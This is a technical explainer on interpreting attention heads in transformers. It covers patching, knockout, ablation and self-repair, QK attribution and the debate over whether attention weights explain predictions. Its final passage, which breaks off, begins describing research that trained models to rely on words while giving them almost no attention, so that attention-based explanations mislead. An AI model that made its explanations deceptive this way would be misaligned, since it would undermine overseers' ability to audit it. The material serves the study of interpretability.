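Patching one head often had too little effect to change the model's answer, so Sen Sharma and colleagues trained a mask that switches the patch on or off for each head, with a penalty for selecting many heads. For object categories, patching the selected heads made the intended item the model's top choice from the list in 86.3 percent of tests. Patching the same heads worked in only 4.1 percent of tests when the task was to find a rhyming word. It also worked poorly when the question came before the list, because the model then relies more on marking each matching item as it processes the list, and the query at the end matters less.

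*What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* calculates how much a researcher can miss by patching one place at a time. 

In this 2026 paper, the effect of two components on the output is a third-degree polynomial with ten terms. Three of them ($xy$, $x^2y$ and $xy^2$) multiply the two components together. If the components feed into the output through a linear map plus a constant, patching one component at a time can't detect those three terms, which are 30 percent of the total. With five components, the share rises to 71.4 percent. These results are for idealised cases, but they give a reason to patch heads in groups as well as singly.

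### A task with a different answer for each patch

Most patching experiments measure whether the output moves towards the clean answer. In *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026) designed a task in which different kinds of transferred information lead to different answers. They gave the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B a strip of panels, each containing a shape and a letter, and asked questions such as "What is the letter inside the star?"

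The source run asks about a heart and the target run about a star, with a different image. Suppose the heart is in panel 2 and the star in panel 5 of the source image, while the target image has the heart in panel 4 and the star in panel 1. The researchers patched activations at the word that names the shape. In every case below, the model's answer is a letter from the target image:

| Patched from the source run | Panel the answer comes from | Share of cases |
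|---|---|---|
| Queries of 8 heads | 4, the heart in the target image | 81.0% |
| Image keys read by 8 heads | 5, the star's place in the source image | 83.1% |
| Both | 2, the heart's place in the source image | 95.0% |
| Image values read by 16 heads | 1, the original answer | 95.4% |

So the queries carry the request, and the keys carry the image's layout. The values at this stage don't carry the letter, which the model reads later from the target image.

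Patching many heads at once could change an answer simply by disturbing the model. To rule this out, Gandikota and colleagues repeated each test with the same number of random heads from the same layers. Patching the outputs of 16 selected heads moved the answer to the source's panel in 85.9 percent of cases, compared with at most 0.1 percent for random heads. They ranked the heads on 200 pairs of runs, used another 100 to choose how many to patch, and reported results on 500 more. Separate pairs matter because some heads could rank highly on the first 200 by chance.

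The study also compares heads found by patching with heads found by looking at attention patterns. Earlier work had identified "gaze heads", which attend to the part of an image that the model is describing. Patching the queries of the top 100 gaze heads moved the answer in 64.2 percent of cases. With only 32 heads chosen by patching, the figure was 74.0 percent, and 23 of the 32 were also among the 100. The comparison somewhat favours the smaller set, because the researchers chose it on the task used for the comparison, whereas the gaze heads came from descriptions of comic panels.

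Other studies patch between prompts that differ much more. For example, *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) copied head outputs from prompts with ten examples into prompts with one.

### The corrupted prompt and the metric

Some researchers corrupt a prompt by adding random noise to the embeddings of its key words, so they don't have to write a matching second prompt. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared this with replacing the words with similar ones. When they patched MLPs in GPT-2 XL on factual questions, noise produced a clear peak around layer 16 that was 2 to 5 times as high as the peak with replaced words.

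The two methods also picked out different heads in the indirect-object task. With noise, head L0H10 appeared to harm the model's performance, although Wang and colleagues had found that it helps. The head normally attends from the repeated name to its first occurrence, but noise largely removed this pattern. L0H10 is in the first layer, where it receives the noisy embeddings directly. Noise also disrupted the name movers' attention, while replacing the word preserved their patterns but swapped the two names' roles. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise gives the layers inputs unlike any they normally process, and recommend replacing words instead.

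A pattern patch can also create an unnatural state, because it combines attention weights from one prompt with value vectors from another. The mismatch is small when the prompts differ by one name, but it could be large if they had different sentence structures.

The choice of metric can also hide heads. If the right name has a probability of 2 percent in the corrupted run, a harmful head can lower it by at most 2 percentage points, however strong its effect on the logits. When they corrupted prompts by replacing words, Zhang and Nanda detected both negative name movers by logit difference but only one by probability. With either metric, they detected at most one of the three name movers. They conclude that finding the whole circuit also requires path patching and manual inspection.

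Logit difference can also miss effects of a patch, because it compares only two words. A patch could make "the" the most likely next word without changing the difference between "Mary" and "John". Checking the model's top few predictions after a patch would reveal this.

### Knockout before and after the softmax

Attention knockout blocks attention from a query position to chosen key positions. It needs no second prompt, so it can test weights that would be the same in both runs of a patching experiment, such as those of the S-inhibition heads.

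The result depends on whether the block comes before or after the softmax. Here is the worked row with attention to "the" blocked both ways:

| | Sequence start | the | cat | sat | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.81 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 1 |
| Score set to minus infinity | 0.91 | 0 | 0.045 | 0.045 | 1 |
| Weight set to zero | 0.81 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.89 |

Blocking the 0.11 weight before the softmax multiplies all the other weights by the same factor, about 1.12. The largest weight gains the most, so about 0.10 of the 0.11 goes to the attention sink. Setting the weight to zero after the softmax leaves the other weights unchanged, so the row no longer sums to one.

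Blocking before rather than after the softmax makes little difference to the head output in this row if the sink's value vector is short. With the value vectors from the table of contribution weights, the output is about (0.05, 0.05) when blocking before and (0.04, 0.04) when blocking after.

Setting the sink's score to minus infinity before the softmax increases the other three weights more than fivefold, to 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21, and the length of the head output from 0.26 to 0.96. Setting the sink's weight to zero after the softmax instead reduces the length to 0.18. If performance drops in the first case, the cause might be the larger contributions of the other words rather than the loss of anything in the sink.

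Zeroing a weight after the softmax removes exactly what one position contributed through that head, so it is better for measuring that contribution. Blocking the score before the softmax is better for testing how the head would behave if the position were unavailable. It keeps the row's weights summing to 1 and works with fused kernels that accept a custom mask.

In TransformerLens, the two versions use different hook points. This code blocks attention from the last token to "Mary", at index 4, in head L9H9:

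```python
def block_score(scores, hook):
    scores = scores.clone()
    scores[:, 9, -1, 4] = float("-inf")
    return scores

def zero_weight(pattern, hook):
    pattern = pattern.clone()
    pattern[:, 9, -1, 4] = 0
    return pattern

before = bridge.run_with_hooks(
    clean, fwd_hooks=[("blocks.9.attn.hook_attn_scores", block_score)])
after = bridge.run_with_hooks(
    clean, fwd_hooks=[("blocks.9.attn.hook_pattern", zero_weight)])
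```

If a researcher blocks every position that a query can attend to, the softmax divides zero by zero. This happens easily at the first position, which can attend only to itself.

A knockout blocks only the direct route between two positions. In the panel task, Gandikota and colleagues blocked the 32 gaze heads from attending to the image at the token where the model answers. The model still gave the right letter in 88.2 percent of cases, because tokens earlier in the prompt had also picked up the letter from the image. When the researchers blocked this indirect route too, only 2.6 percent of answers stayed correct, so the first result alone would have wrongly suggested that these heads hardly matter.

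Another group, the "relay heads", carries the location of the right panel from the word for the shape to the token where the model answers. Blocking their attention to the text left only 7.8 percent of answers unchanged, compared with 99.8 percent for random heads from the same layers.

### Selective heads that the model can do without

A head that puts most of its weight on a few positions seems to have a specific function. Ablation tests whether the model depends on that function. The simplest kind sets the head's output to zero, but zero may be an unusual value for the head, and later layers may rely on its average output. Wang and colleagues got noisy results with zero ablation.

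They switched to mean ablation, which replaces the head's output with its average over other sentences. These sentences followed the same templates but used three unrelated names, so no name occurred twice. The average kept what the head always adds in such sentences, including information about their grammar, and removed the information about which name was repeated.

*Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (Gupta, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared the selectivity of attention heads with the effect of ablating them in TabPFN-2.5, a transformer that predicts values in tables. The attention module studied has three heads per layer. On a dataset where the model had to predict $a \times b + c$, heads 0 and 2 in the first layer both had a normalized attention entropy of 0.22, so their rows were equally concentrated. Ablating head 2 changed the predictions by 0.076 standard deviations, but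 ablating head 0 had almost no effect. On a second dataset, the entropies were also close (0.22 for head 0 and 0.24 for head 2), and again only head 2 mattered.

Patching gave different results on the first dataset. All three heads could restore similar amounts of the clean prediction, and head 2 had its largest effect in layer 6, not the first layer. This may be because several heads carry overlapping information, so each can restore the prediction but the model can do without most of them. This clear counterexample shows that low entropy doesn't make a head necessary, though two artificial datasets are too few to establish a general rule about TabPFN.

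### Self-repair

A small ablation effect can also mean that other parts of the model made up for the loss. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5 percent because other heads in the later layers took over. They called the eight strongest of these "backup name movers". Four had behaved much like name movers before the ablation, while others had attended to both names or mainly to the repeated one.

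The TransformerLens demo measures the effect for one head. Before ablation, L9H9 contributes 2.99 to the logit difference of 3.55. If nothing else changed, removing its output at the last token would leave a difference of 0.57. The actual difference is 2.92, so the rest of the model offsets nearly 80 percent of the loss. About 1 of the recovered logit difference comes from the negative name mover L10H7, which lowers the correct name's logit less than before. Another 0.8 comes from the backup name mover L10H10.

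Part of the compensation is arithmetic. Removing a head's output can shorten the vector in the residual stream, in which case the final normalization divides by a smaller number and every remaining contribution grows. In the demo, they grew by a factor of only 1.04, too little to explain the result.

Wang and colleagues suspected that the backup heads came from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a model during training. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports the same kind of compensation between attention layers in models trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found self-repair in several model families when they ablated single heads on ordinary training text. The repair was incomplete on average and varied widely between prompts, sometimes more than making up for the lost effect. They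 traced it to the change in normalization and to small sets of neurons in the MLPs.

Because of this variation, a researcher can't correct for self-repair by multiplying every ablation effect by the same constant. Reporting a head's direct contribution next to the effect of ablating it, as the demo does, is more informative. Researchers can also ablate likely backups along with the head. Backup mechanisms may also have been one reason that changing a single query was too weak in Sen Sharma and colleagues' patching experiments.

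### Freezing the patterns

To freeze attention patterns, a researcher records them in a normal run and reuses them in a second run while changing something else. The query and key calculations then have no effect on the frozen heads. The value vectors, MLPs and normalization still respond to the change, so the frozen heads can move different information between tokens, but only with the original attention weights.

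This code removes the output of L9H9 at the last token and freezes every other pattern in the model:

```python
_, saved = bridge.run_with_cache(
    clean, names_filter=lambda n: n.endswith("attn.hook_pattern"))

def freeze_and_ablate(pattern, hook):
    frozen = saved[hook.name].clone()
    if hook.name == "blocks.9.attn.hook_pattern":
        frozen[:, 9, -1] = 0          # a row of zeros gives no head output
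    return frozen

frozen_logits = bridge.run_with_hooks(
    clean, fwd_hooks=[(n, freeze_and_ablate) for n in saved.keys()])
```

Comparing the result with an ordinary ablation of L9H9 separates two kinds of self-repair. If the logit difference falls much further with frozen patterns, later heads had been compensating by attending elsewhere. Any remaining compensation must come from the value vectors, the MLPs or the normalization.

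Kamath and colleagues found evidence of the first kind in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model completed "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally", and they tried to stop this by removing a feature that certain heads used to find the name. They had to intervene on roughly 3 to 10 percent of all heads. When they froze the attention patterns of the other heads, they got the same effect by intervening on fewer than half as many. They suspect that when one head stops attending to the name, a later head starts attending to it, but they left closer study to future work.

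A researcher can also freeze a few heads to test whether an effect passes through them. Gandikota and colleagues patched the location of the source's panel into the target run but held the gaze heads' queries at their original values. The model kept its original answer in 98.4 percent of cases. When they held the queries of random heads instead, the patch still changed the answer in 86.5 percent of cases. The patched location therefore affects the answer through the gaze heads' queries.

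Freezing every attention pattern can hide the part of the computation that matters most. In the indirect-object task, the name movers answer correctly because their attention depends on which name occurs twice. If a researcher changed the repeated name but kept all the old patterns, the name movers would keep attending to the old answer, so the experiment would greatly underestimate the effect of the change.

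The same limit affected Anthropic's attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how features in a model influence one another. The method holds attention patterns fixed so that the influence between features stays linear. For the prompt about Aunt Sally, the graph connected the word "Sally" directly to the prediction "Sally". Kamath and colleagues point out that this doesn't show why the heads attended to that word rather than another.

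## Explaining why a head attends where it does

To explain why a head attended to "Sally", a researcher has to go back from the attention weight to the score and find which properties of the two positions made the score high. Kamath and colleagues do this with a method they call QK attribution.

### Expanding the score into feature pairs

A feature is a direction in activation space that tends to represent one recognisable concept, such as "name of an aunt or uncle". A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns a large dictionary of features by reconstructing each activation vector from only a few of those features.

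With a dictionary for the residual stream, the vector at position $i$ becomes

$$x_i = \sum_m f_m(i)\, d_m + \beta + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $d_m$ is the direction of feature $m$, $f_m(i)$ is how active it is at position $i$ (usually zero), $\beta$ is a constant bias and $\varepsilon_i$ is whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. Substituting this into the formula for the score, at both positions, gives one term for every pair of features:

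$$s_{ij} = \sum_m \sum_n f_m(i)\, f_n(j)\, G_{mn} + \text{terms with } \beta \text{ or } \varepsilon, \qquad G_{mn} = \frac{d_m W_Q W_K^{\top} d_n^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) points out that $G_{mn}$ depends only on the parameters, and that the text determines how active each feature is.

For example, Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Mary Sue. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt Mary" with "Sue". The features below are ones that Kamath and colleagues found on this prompt, but the numbers are invented. The query position is the second "Mary" and the key position is "Sue":

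| Query feature | Key: "token after Mary" (activation 1) | Key: "name of aunt or uncle" (activation 2) |
|---|---|---|
| "Mary" (activation 2) | 2 × 1 × 1.5 = 3.0 | 2 × 2 × 0.05 = 0.2 |
| "Name of aunt or uncle" (activation 1) | 1 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.1 | 1 × 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 |

The four terms add up to 4.5. If the bias and error terms add another 0.5, the score is 5.0. The pairing of "Mary" with "token after Mary" ranks first, and the pairing of the two aunt-or-uncle features ranks second. Kamath and colleagues also found weak cross terms on the real prompt, so the head seems to respond to two separate matches. They call even this explanation a "dramatic oversimplification", because several other pairs contributed too.

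The dictionary that Luger and colleagues use has ten million features, which allows $10^{14}$ pairs. A pair contributes only if both features are active, so the code can skip the rest:

```python
a, b = fq.nonzero()[:, 0], fk.nonzero()[:, 0]    # active features
Q = (fq[a][:, None] * dec[a]) @ W_Q              # one head's W_Q
K = (fk[b][:, None] * dec[b]) @ W_K
terms = Q @ K.T / d_k ** 0.5                     # one entry per pair
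```

### Head loadings

QK attribution explains one head at a time, so a researcher first needs to know which heads matter. Head loadings measure how much each head contributes to a link between two features. For a source feature $m$ at position $j$ and a target feature $n$ at position $i$ in the next layer, the loading of head $h$ is

$$L_h = f_m(j)\, f_n(i)\; a^{h}_{ij}\; \left(d_m W_V^{h} W_O^{h} d_n^{\top}\right)$$

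The last factor measures how strongly the head's OV circuit turns the source feature into the target feature. With both activations at 1, a head with an attention weight of 0.9 and an OV factor of 0.1 has a loading of 0.09. A head with a weight of 0.3 and an OV factor of 1 has a loading of 0.3, so it contributes more to the link even though it attends less.

If the features are several layers apart, information can pass through many chains of heads. With 32 heads per layer and the option of skipping each layer, five layers allow $33^5$ chains, about 39 million. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by training an autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer, so that each link passes through at most one head. The drawback is that links through the MLPs are no longer linear, and an attribution may hold only for the prompt being analyzed.

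### Aunt Sally

On the Aunt Sally prompt, the heads with high loadings attended to "Sally" both because it was a name and because it was specifically the name of an aunt or uncle. In the steering test mentioned earlier, Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally" only from those heads' QK circuits, so the heads could still have copied "Sally" if they had attended to it. The model stopped repeating the name and predicted generic names for aunts.

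An earlier group of heads had marked "Sally" as an aunt's name by attending from "Sally" to the "Aunt" before it. Their scores came mostly from "first name" features on the query side and "title preceding name" features on the key side. The key-side features are also active on words like "Mr.". In a heat map of this prompt, these heads would look like ordinary previous-token heads. Kamath and colleagues left out the effect of position, which should matter if a text mentions several people with titles.

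### Choosing a multiple-choice answer

Another prompt asks when World War II ended and offers (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. Haiku answers "B". In the heads that carry this answer forward, key-side "correct answer" features interact with a query-side feature that Luger and colleagues describe as "about to say an answer to a multiple choice question". The query-side bias also interacts with the "correct answer" features, so these heads tend to attend to correct answers even outside multiple-choice questions.

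Steering means adding or subtracting a feature's direction during a run. The steering test reduced the "correct answer" features on the tokens of option B and, in some runs, also added them to option A or C. This changed the model's answer, which supports the attribution.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) applies the method to a case where these heads fail. The test set had 129 questions with two options each, and Haiku answered all of them correctly. When the prompt first stated an intention to use the answer for harm, accuracy fell to 48.1 percent, close to chance. The "correct answer" feature was still more active on the correct option in 93 percent of cases, but the heads often attended to the wrong one.

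QK attribution pointed to a "refuse and redirect" feature on the query side and "harm detection" features on the key side. Their interaction lowered the attention score and was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random feature pairs. Steering against the "refuse and redirect" feature raised accuracy to 93 percent.

On the key side, reducing "harm detection" on the correct option didn't consistently restore the answer, but adding it to the wrong option raised accuracy to 81 percent. Anthropic suggests that removing one harm-related feature is not enough because several may be involved.

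### Bananas and matching properties

Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether the color of a banana is yellow and "No" when the color is red. Kamath and colleagues expected the model to work out the color of a banana and then compare it with the stated one, but they found no clear evidence of this. They found two groups of heads that attend from the color back to "banana":

| Heads | Effect of "yellow" with "banana" on the score | Effect of "red" with "banana" on the score |
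|---|---|---|
| Concordance heads | raises it | lowers it |
| Discordance heads | lowers it | raises it |

When a concordance head attends to "banana", its OV circuit writes a feature for plausible properties, which leads to "Yes". A discordance head writes a feature for discordant statements, which leads to "No".

The steering test used the "yellow" prompt, adding a "red" feature to the heads' queries and subtracting a "yellow" one. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed to "No". Changing "No" to "Yes" through the concordance heads took stronger steering than the reverse change through the discordance heads. This may be because several checks must succeed before the model accepts a statement, while one failure is enough to reject it.

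The same heads seem to check sums. When the model is asked whether 18+5=23, a feature at "23" for numbers at intervals of five interacts with the "5". The eigenvalues of the QK matrix provide further evidence that doesn't depend on the autoencoder. They are mostly positive for concordance heads and mostly negative for discordance heads.

### Competition between positions

QK attribution explains a score, but the weight also depends on the scores of all the other positions. In the "Mary Sue" example, the first "Mary" is also part of the aunt's name, so the second-ranked pair might also add 1.2 to the score for that "Mary". The pair would then help explain why the head attends more to "Sue" than to "sad", but not why it attends more to "Sue" than to "Mary". A researcher should compare the terms at the chosen position with those at the positions with the closest scores.

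Likewise, in the harm experiment, if "harm detection" lowered the scores of both options equally, the ratio between their weights would stay the same. The feature can favor the wrong option only by being more active on the right one, which fits the finding that adding it to the wrong option restores many correct answers.

Some behaviour exists only because tokens compete for attention. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, describe rules such as "a Canadian city followed by 'speaks' promotes 'English'". "Montreal" can work against this rule by getting a higher attention score than the other cities while its value vector doesn't promote "English". If a text mentions both Vancouver and Montreal, Montreal takes attention from Vancouver. In GPT-2 Small, they found such distractors for at least a quarter of the first-layer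 features they examined. Examining only the link from "speaks" to "Vancouver" would miss this effect, and Luger and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in their own work.

### Position, normalization and missing features

Rotary position embeddings insert a rotation between $W_Q$ and $W_K^{\top}$, and this rotation depends on the distance between the two positions. The same pair of features therefore has a different $G_{mn}$ at each distance, so a table computed for neighbouring tokens may be wrong for tokens 500 positions apart.

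Some models rotate only part of each query and key, which lets researchers separate the influence of content from that of position. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) does this for a head that helps match closing brackets with opening ones. The head's largest weight fell on the correct bracket in 17.6 percent of cases. With only the 192 unrotated coordinates, the figure was 15.3 percent, and with only the 64 rotated ones, it was 0.04 percent.

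A second test, which would also work in models that rotate everything, replaced the key at the right bracket with one from the same position in another text, where the bracket was of a different type. The average weight fell from 0.18 to 0.06. Since the position hadn't changed, the content must have caused the drop.

Normalization divides all the features at a position by the same number, so they depend on one another. QK attribution treats that divisor as fixed, which is fine for describing a run, but steering changes it, and so does ablating a head. If a feature of length 6 is at right angles to a remainder of length 8, the whole vector has length 10. Removing the feature shrinks the vector to length 8, so every other term from that position grows by a quarter.

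The reconstruction error is harder to deal with because a large term containing $\varepsilon$ has no description. Kamath and colleagues could not fully trace how "correct answer" features arise on "1945" because error terms obscured the inputs from other tokens. Anthropic also found error terms that interacted with the "refuse and redirect" feature.

In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained matched pairs of one-dimensional query and key features on the attention patterns themselves. The pairs didn't reproduce the patterns well, and about 1,000 induction features accounted for nearly all of what they did reproduce.

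### Directions from the head's own parameters

Singular value decomposition avoids the reconstruction error altogether. It splits the QK matrix into at most $d_k$ pairs of directions, $u_r$ for the query side and $v_r$ for the key side, each with a strength $\sigma_r$:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_k}} \sum_r (x_i \cdot u_r)\, \sigma_r\, (v_r \cdot x_j)$$

The sum is exact and needs no training, but the directions are not guaranteed to mean anything. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, studied this in a small artificial model with known features. When they trained a head to attend whenever a certain pair of features was present, its strongest singular directions aligned with that pair.

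The features in real models are unknown, so they instead tested the prediction that a few directions account for most of the amount by which a score exceeds the average of the competing scores. In the Pythia-160M heads they examined, one to four directions were typically enough, and the concentration disappeared when they rotated the directions at random. The count may be somewhat low, because it stops once the chosen terms reach the total, even if large positive and negative terms remain and cancel each other out.

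Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, build a tracing method on these directions, called ACC++. It works on the attention weight itself:

1. Split the residual stream into the outputs of the embedding and of each earlier head and MLP.
2. Split each output along the head's singular directions.
3. Estimate how much each piece adds to the weight after the softmax.
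4. Remove the pieces in that order, recomputing the row each time, until the weight falls below a threshold.

Step 4 recomputes the whole row, so the result reflects competition between positions. ACC++ also moves rotations and biases into the token vectors, so one QK matrix per head is enough.

For the indirect-object task, the method shows that the name mover L9H9 in GPT-2 Small finds the correct name differently depending on whether that name comes first or second. In "Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair, and L9H9 matches that mark. When the correct name comes first, L9H9 relies on more general cues about sentence structure.

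A language model wrote the descriptions of these signals, and a statistical test checked whether they fitted the texts better than chance. In GPT-2 Small, 63 percent of the descriptions passed, compared with 50 percent in Pythia-160M and 31 percent in the larger Gemma-2 2B. ACC++ also doesn't explain why an MLP wrote a signal.

A researcher who already suspects a particular property can look for it directly. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) average the products of query and key coordinates over pairs that match on the property, then subtract the average over pairs that don't. The strongest directions in the difference should represent the property.

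They applied this to heads in Llama-3.1-8B that select list items by category, like those that Sen Sharma and colleagues studied. Each of five categories, such as fruits or animals, took up one dimension. Swapping two items' keys within this five-dimensional space moved much, but not all, of the attention from one item to the other. The method also shows how much of each score the chosen properties leave unexplained, but it can't identify properties that nobody thought to test.

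### Models trained for sparse attention

If dozens of heads carry one link, even good explanations of each head can together be too long to use. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (Draye, Lei and colleagues, 2025) changes the model instead. It gives every pair of positions an on-off gate and continues training with a penalty on open gates, while holding the prediction loss close to its original value. GPT-2 kept 0.22 percent of its connections, and its loss rose from 3.48 to about 3.50. OLMo-7B kept 0.44 percent, and its loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29.

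Explaining 90 percent of an average link between features took 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions in the sparse GPT-2 than in the ordinary model. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads in the sparse model carried 80 percent of the link from "large" to "small", compared with more than forty in the ordinary one.

Draye and colleagues say their result agrees with the Haiku study, which included a French version of the same task, but the match is loose. In Haiku, turning down "opposite" features on the query side made the model predict synonyms of "small" instead of "large". In the sparse GPT-2, "opposite" features acted on the key side, and the queries responded mainly to features for bracketed words. The two models may solve the task differently, and the extra training may have changed how GPT-2 solves it. An explanation found in a sparse model therefore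 still needs to be tested in the original.

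## Whether attention weights explain a prediction

People often present a heat map of attention weights as the explanation of a model's answer. They may mean that the weights record what a head computed, that the weights rank the input words by importance, or that the weights caused the answer. These claims need different evidence, and people debating whether attention is an explanation have often confused them with one another.

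The debate began in 2019, mostly over models that were not transformers. A typical model classified texts with a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that processes a text once in each direction and produces a vector for every word. A single attention layer gave each vector a weight and passed the weighted sum to a final classification step. Each text therefore had only one row of attention weights, applied just before the classification step.

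### The case against

Jain and Wallace (2019) argued in *Attention is not Explanation* that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and very different weights should produce a different prediction.

"Attention is not Explanation" (Jain and Wallace, 2019) compared attention weights with gradients and with leave-one-out scores, which measure how far the prediction moves when a word is deleted. It measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which checks for every pair of words whether two rankings put them in the same order. Tau is 1 if all pairs agree and 0 if as many disagree as agree. In the BiLSTM models, the average tau between weights and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47, depending on the dataset and the predicted class. For long film reviews it was 0.37, so the two rankings agreed on about 68 percent of pairs.

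Irrelevant words could lower tau, since their ranking is mostly noise. But that noise should also lower the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out scores, which generally agreed with each other much better than either did with attention.

For the second test, Jain and Wallace kept the word vectors and changed only the weights. Shuffling the weights often made little difference to the prediction, even when one word had most of the weight. For each text, they also searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that changed the prediction by at most 0.01. In one negative film review, the original weights were highest for "waste" and the new ones for "was", but the model's score was 0.01 with either set. Such weights existed for many texts in every dataset. The main exception was the records of patients whom the model classified as diabetic, probably because a few words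 in those records are enough to reveal the diagnosis.

### Why other weights can give the same output

Suppose a head attends to three positions whose value vectors are the single numbers 1, 2 and 3. The attention row (0.5, 0, 0.5) gives an output of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, and the row (0, 1, 0) also gives 2. (A softmax can't produce an exact zero, but it can come arbitrarily close.) Any weighted average of these two rows, such as (0.25, 0.5, 0.25), gives 2 as well.

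In general, adding a change $\delta$ to a row leaves the head output the same if

$$\sum_j \delta_j = 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_j \delta_j v_j = 0$$

The first condition keeps the sum of the weights at one, and the second keeps the weighted sum of value vectors unchanged. In the example, $\delta$ can be any multiple of (1, −2, 1). With $n$ positions and value vectors of $d_v$ numbers, there are $n$ unknowns and $d_v + 1$ equations, so a nonzero solution always exists when $n > d_v + 1$. A head in Llama-3.1-8B has value vectors of 128 numbers, so on a text of 1,000 tokens, its last row can vary in at least 871 independent directions without changing the head output, as long as no weight becomes negative.

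*On Identifiability in Transformers* introduced this argument. It calls attention weights identifiable if the head's output determines them uniquely, and shows that they generally aren't when the text has more tokens than the head has dimensions. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) adds that they are identifiable when the text has no more tokens than the value vector has dimensions.

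Counting directions overstates how freely the weights can vary, because weights can't be negative. If the row in the example is (0, 0, 1), the output is 3, and no other valid row gives 3. A sharply concentrated row may therefore leave little room for other weights that give the same output, even on a long text.

More importantly, the head may be unable to produce an alternative row that would give the same output. For a given text, the parameters and the earlier layers determine the queries and keys, and these determine exactly one row. Even if the query could be chosen freely, some rows would be impossible. Suppose the three keys are also the single numbers 1, 2 and 3. A query $q$ then gives scores of $q$, $2q$ and $3q$, so each weight is the previous one multiplied by the same factor. The only such row with an output of 2 is (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), and the head can't produce (0.5, 0, 0.5) or anything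 close to (0, 1, 0). Real keys have more coordinates, but the same limit applies when a text has many more positions than the keys have coordinates. A model with different parameters might produce the alternative row, but someone would have to find that model and check that it still gives the right answers.

One response to non-uniqueness is to remove the part of each row that doesn't affect the output. The result, called effective attention, is unique, but *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) points out that it is no longer a probability distribution. In the example, both rows become (0.14, 0.29, 0.43), which sums to 0.86. Because the rows are now identical, they no longer distinguish a head that attended to the middle position from one that attended to the two outer ones. The paper proposes a different projection that is also unique but keeps the weights a probability distribution.

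### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the part of the model that computes them and searched for alternatives separately for each text. A film review of average length has 179 weights, which the model reduces to a single score, so one would expect other combinations of weights to produce much the same score. Jain and Wallace had acknowledged that their alternative weights might be very unlikely under the model's own attention parameters.

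Wiegreffe and Pinter also asked whether the models needed attention at all. They trained versions with equal weights on all words and compared the F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and have a maximum of 1:

| Dataset | Learned weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 |
| Long film reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 |
| Short film reviews | 0.831 | 0.822 |
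| Hockey or baseball | 0.942 | 0.934 |
| World or business news | 0.964 | 0.960 |

On the last two datasets, attention adds so little that getting the same predictions with shuffled weights reveals little about whether attention explains a prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter excluded both datasets from their later experiments.

Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained complete models to imitate the original's predictions while producing attention weights as different as possible from the original's. This gave less extreme alternatives than searching text by text, but one model for long film reviews had clearly different weights and an F1 score of 0.906, as good as the original's. They say the existence of such models should worry anyone looking for the one true explanation in the weights.

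To test whether the original weights were better than these alternatives, they gave both to a simpler model that processes each word without its context. The simpler model learned the task while using the supplied weights to combine the words. These are its F1 scores:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | Short reviews | Long reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
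| Learned by the simpler model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversarial BiLSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped the simpler model more than the adversarial ones did on three of the four datasets. The large gap for diabetes is less convincing because that adversarial model was worse at the task, with an F1 score of 0.690. Long reviews are a cleaner comparison because the adversarial model scored 0.905, about the same as the original. Its weights were still much less useful to the simpler model.

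This is good evidence that trained weights aren't arbitrary, since they mark words that are informative even to another model. It is weaker evidence about how the BiLSTM makes its predictions, because an informative word could get a high weight while the BiLSTM took the same information from the vectors of neighbouring words.

Part of the disagreement is about the word "explanation". An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately describes how the model reached its answer. Several plausible explanations can coexist, so an explanation that only needs to be plausible can't be faulted because other weights exist. Wiegreffe and Pinter agree that the other weights are a fair objection to a claim of faithfulness, provided a real model produces them. Kadem and Zheng add that a faithful explanation may be implausible, because a model can use a method that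 people find unintuitive.

### Weights trained to mislead

The gap between plausible and faithful matters most when a developer has a reason to hide something. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, trained models to rely on certain words while giving them almost no attention. They added a penalty to the training loss:

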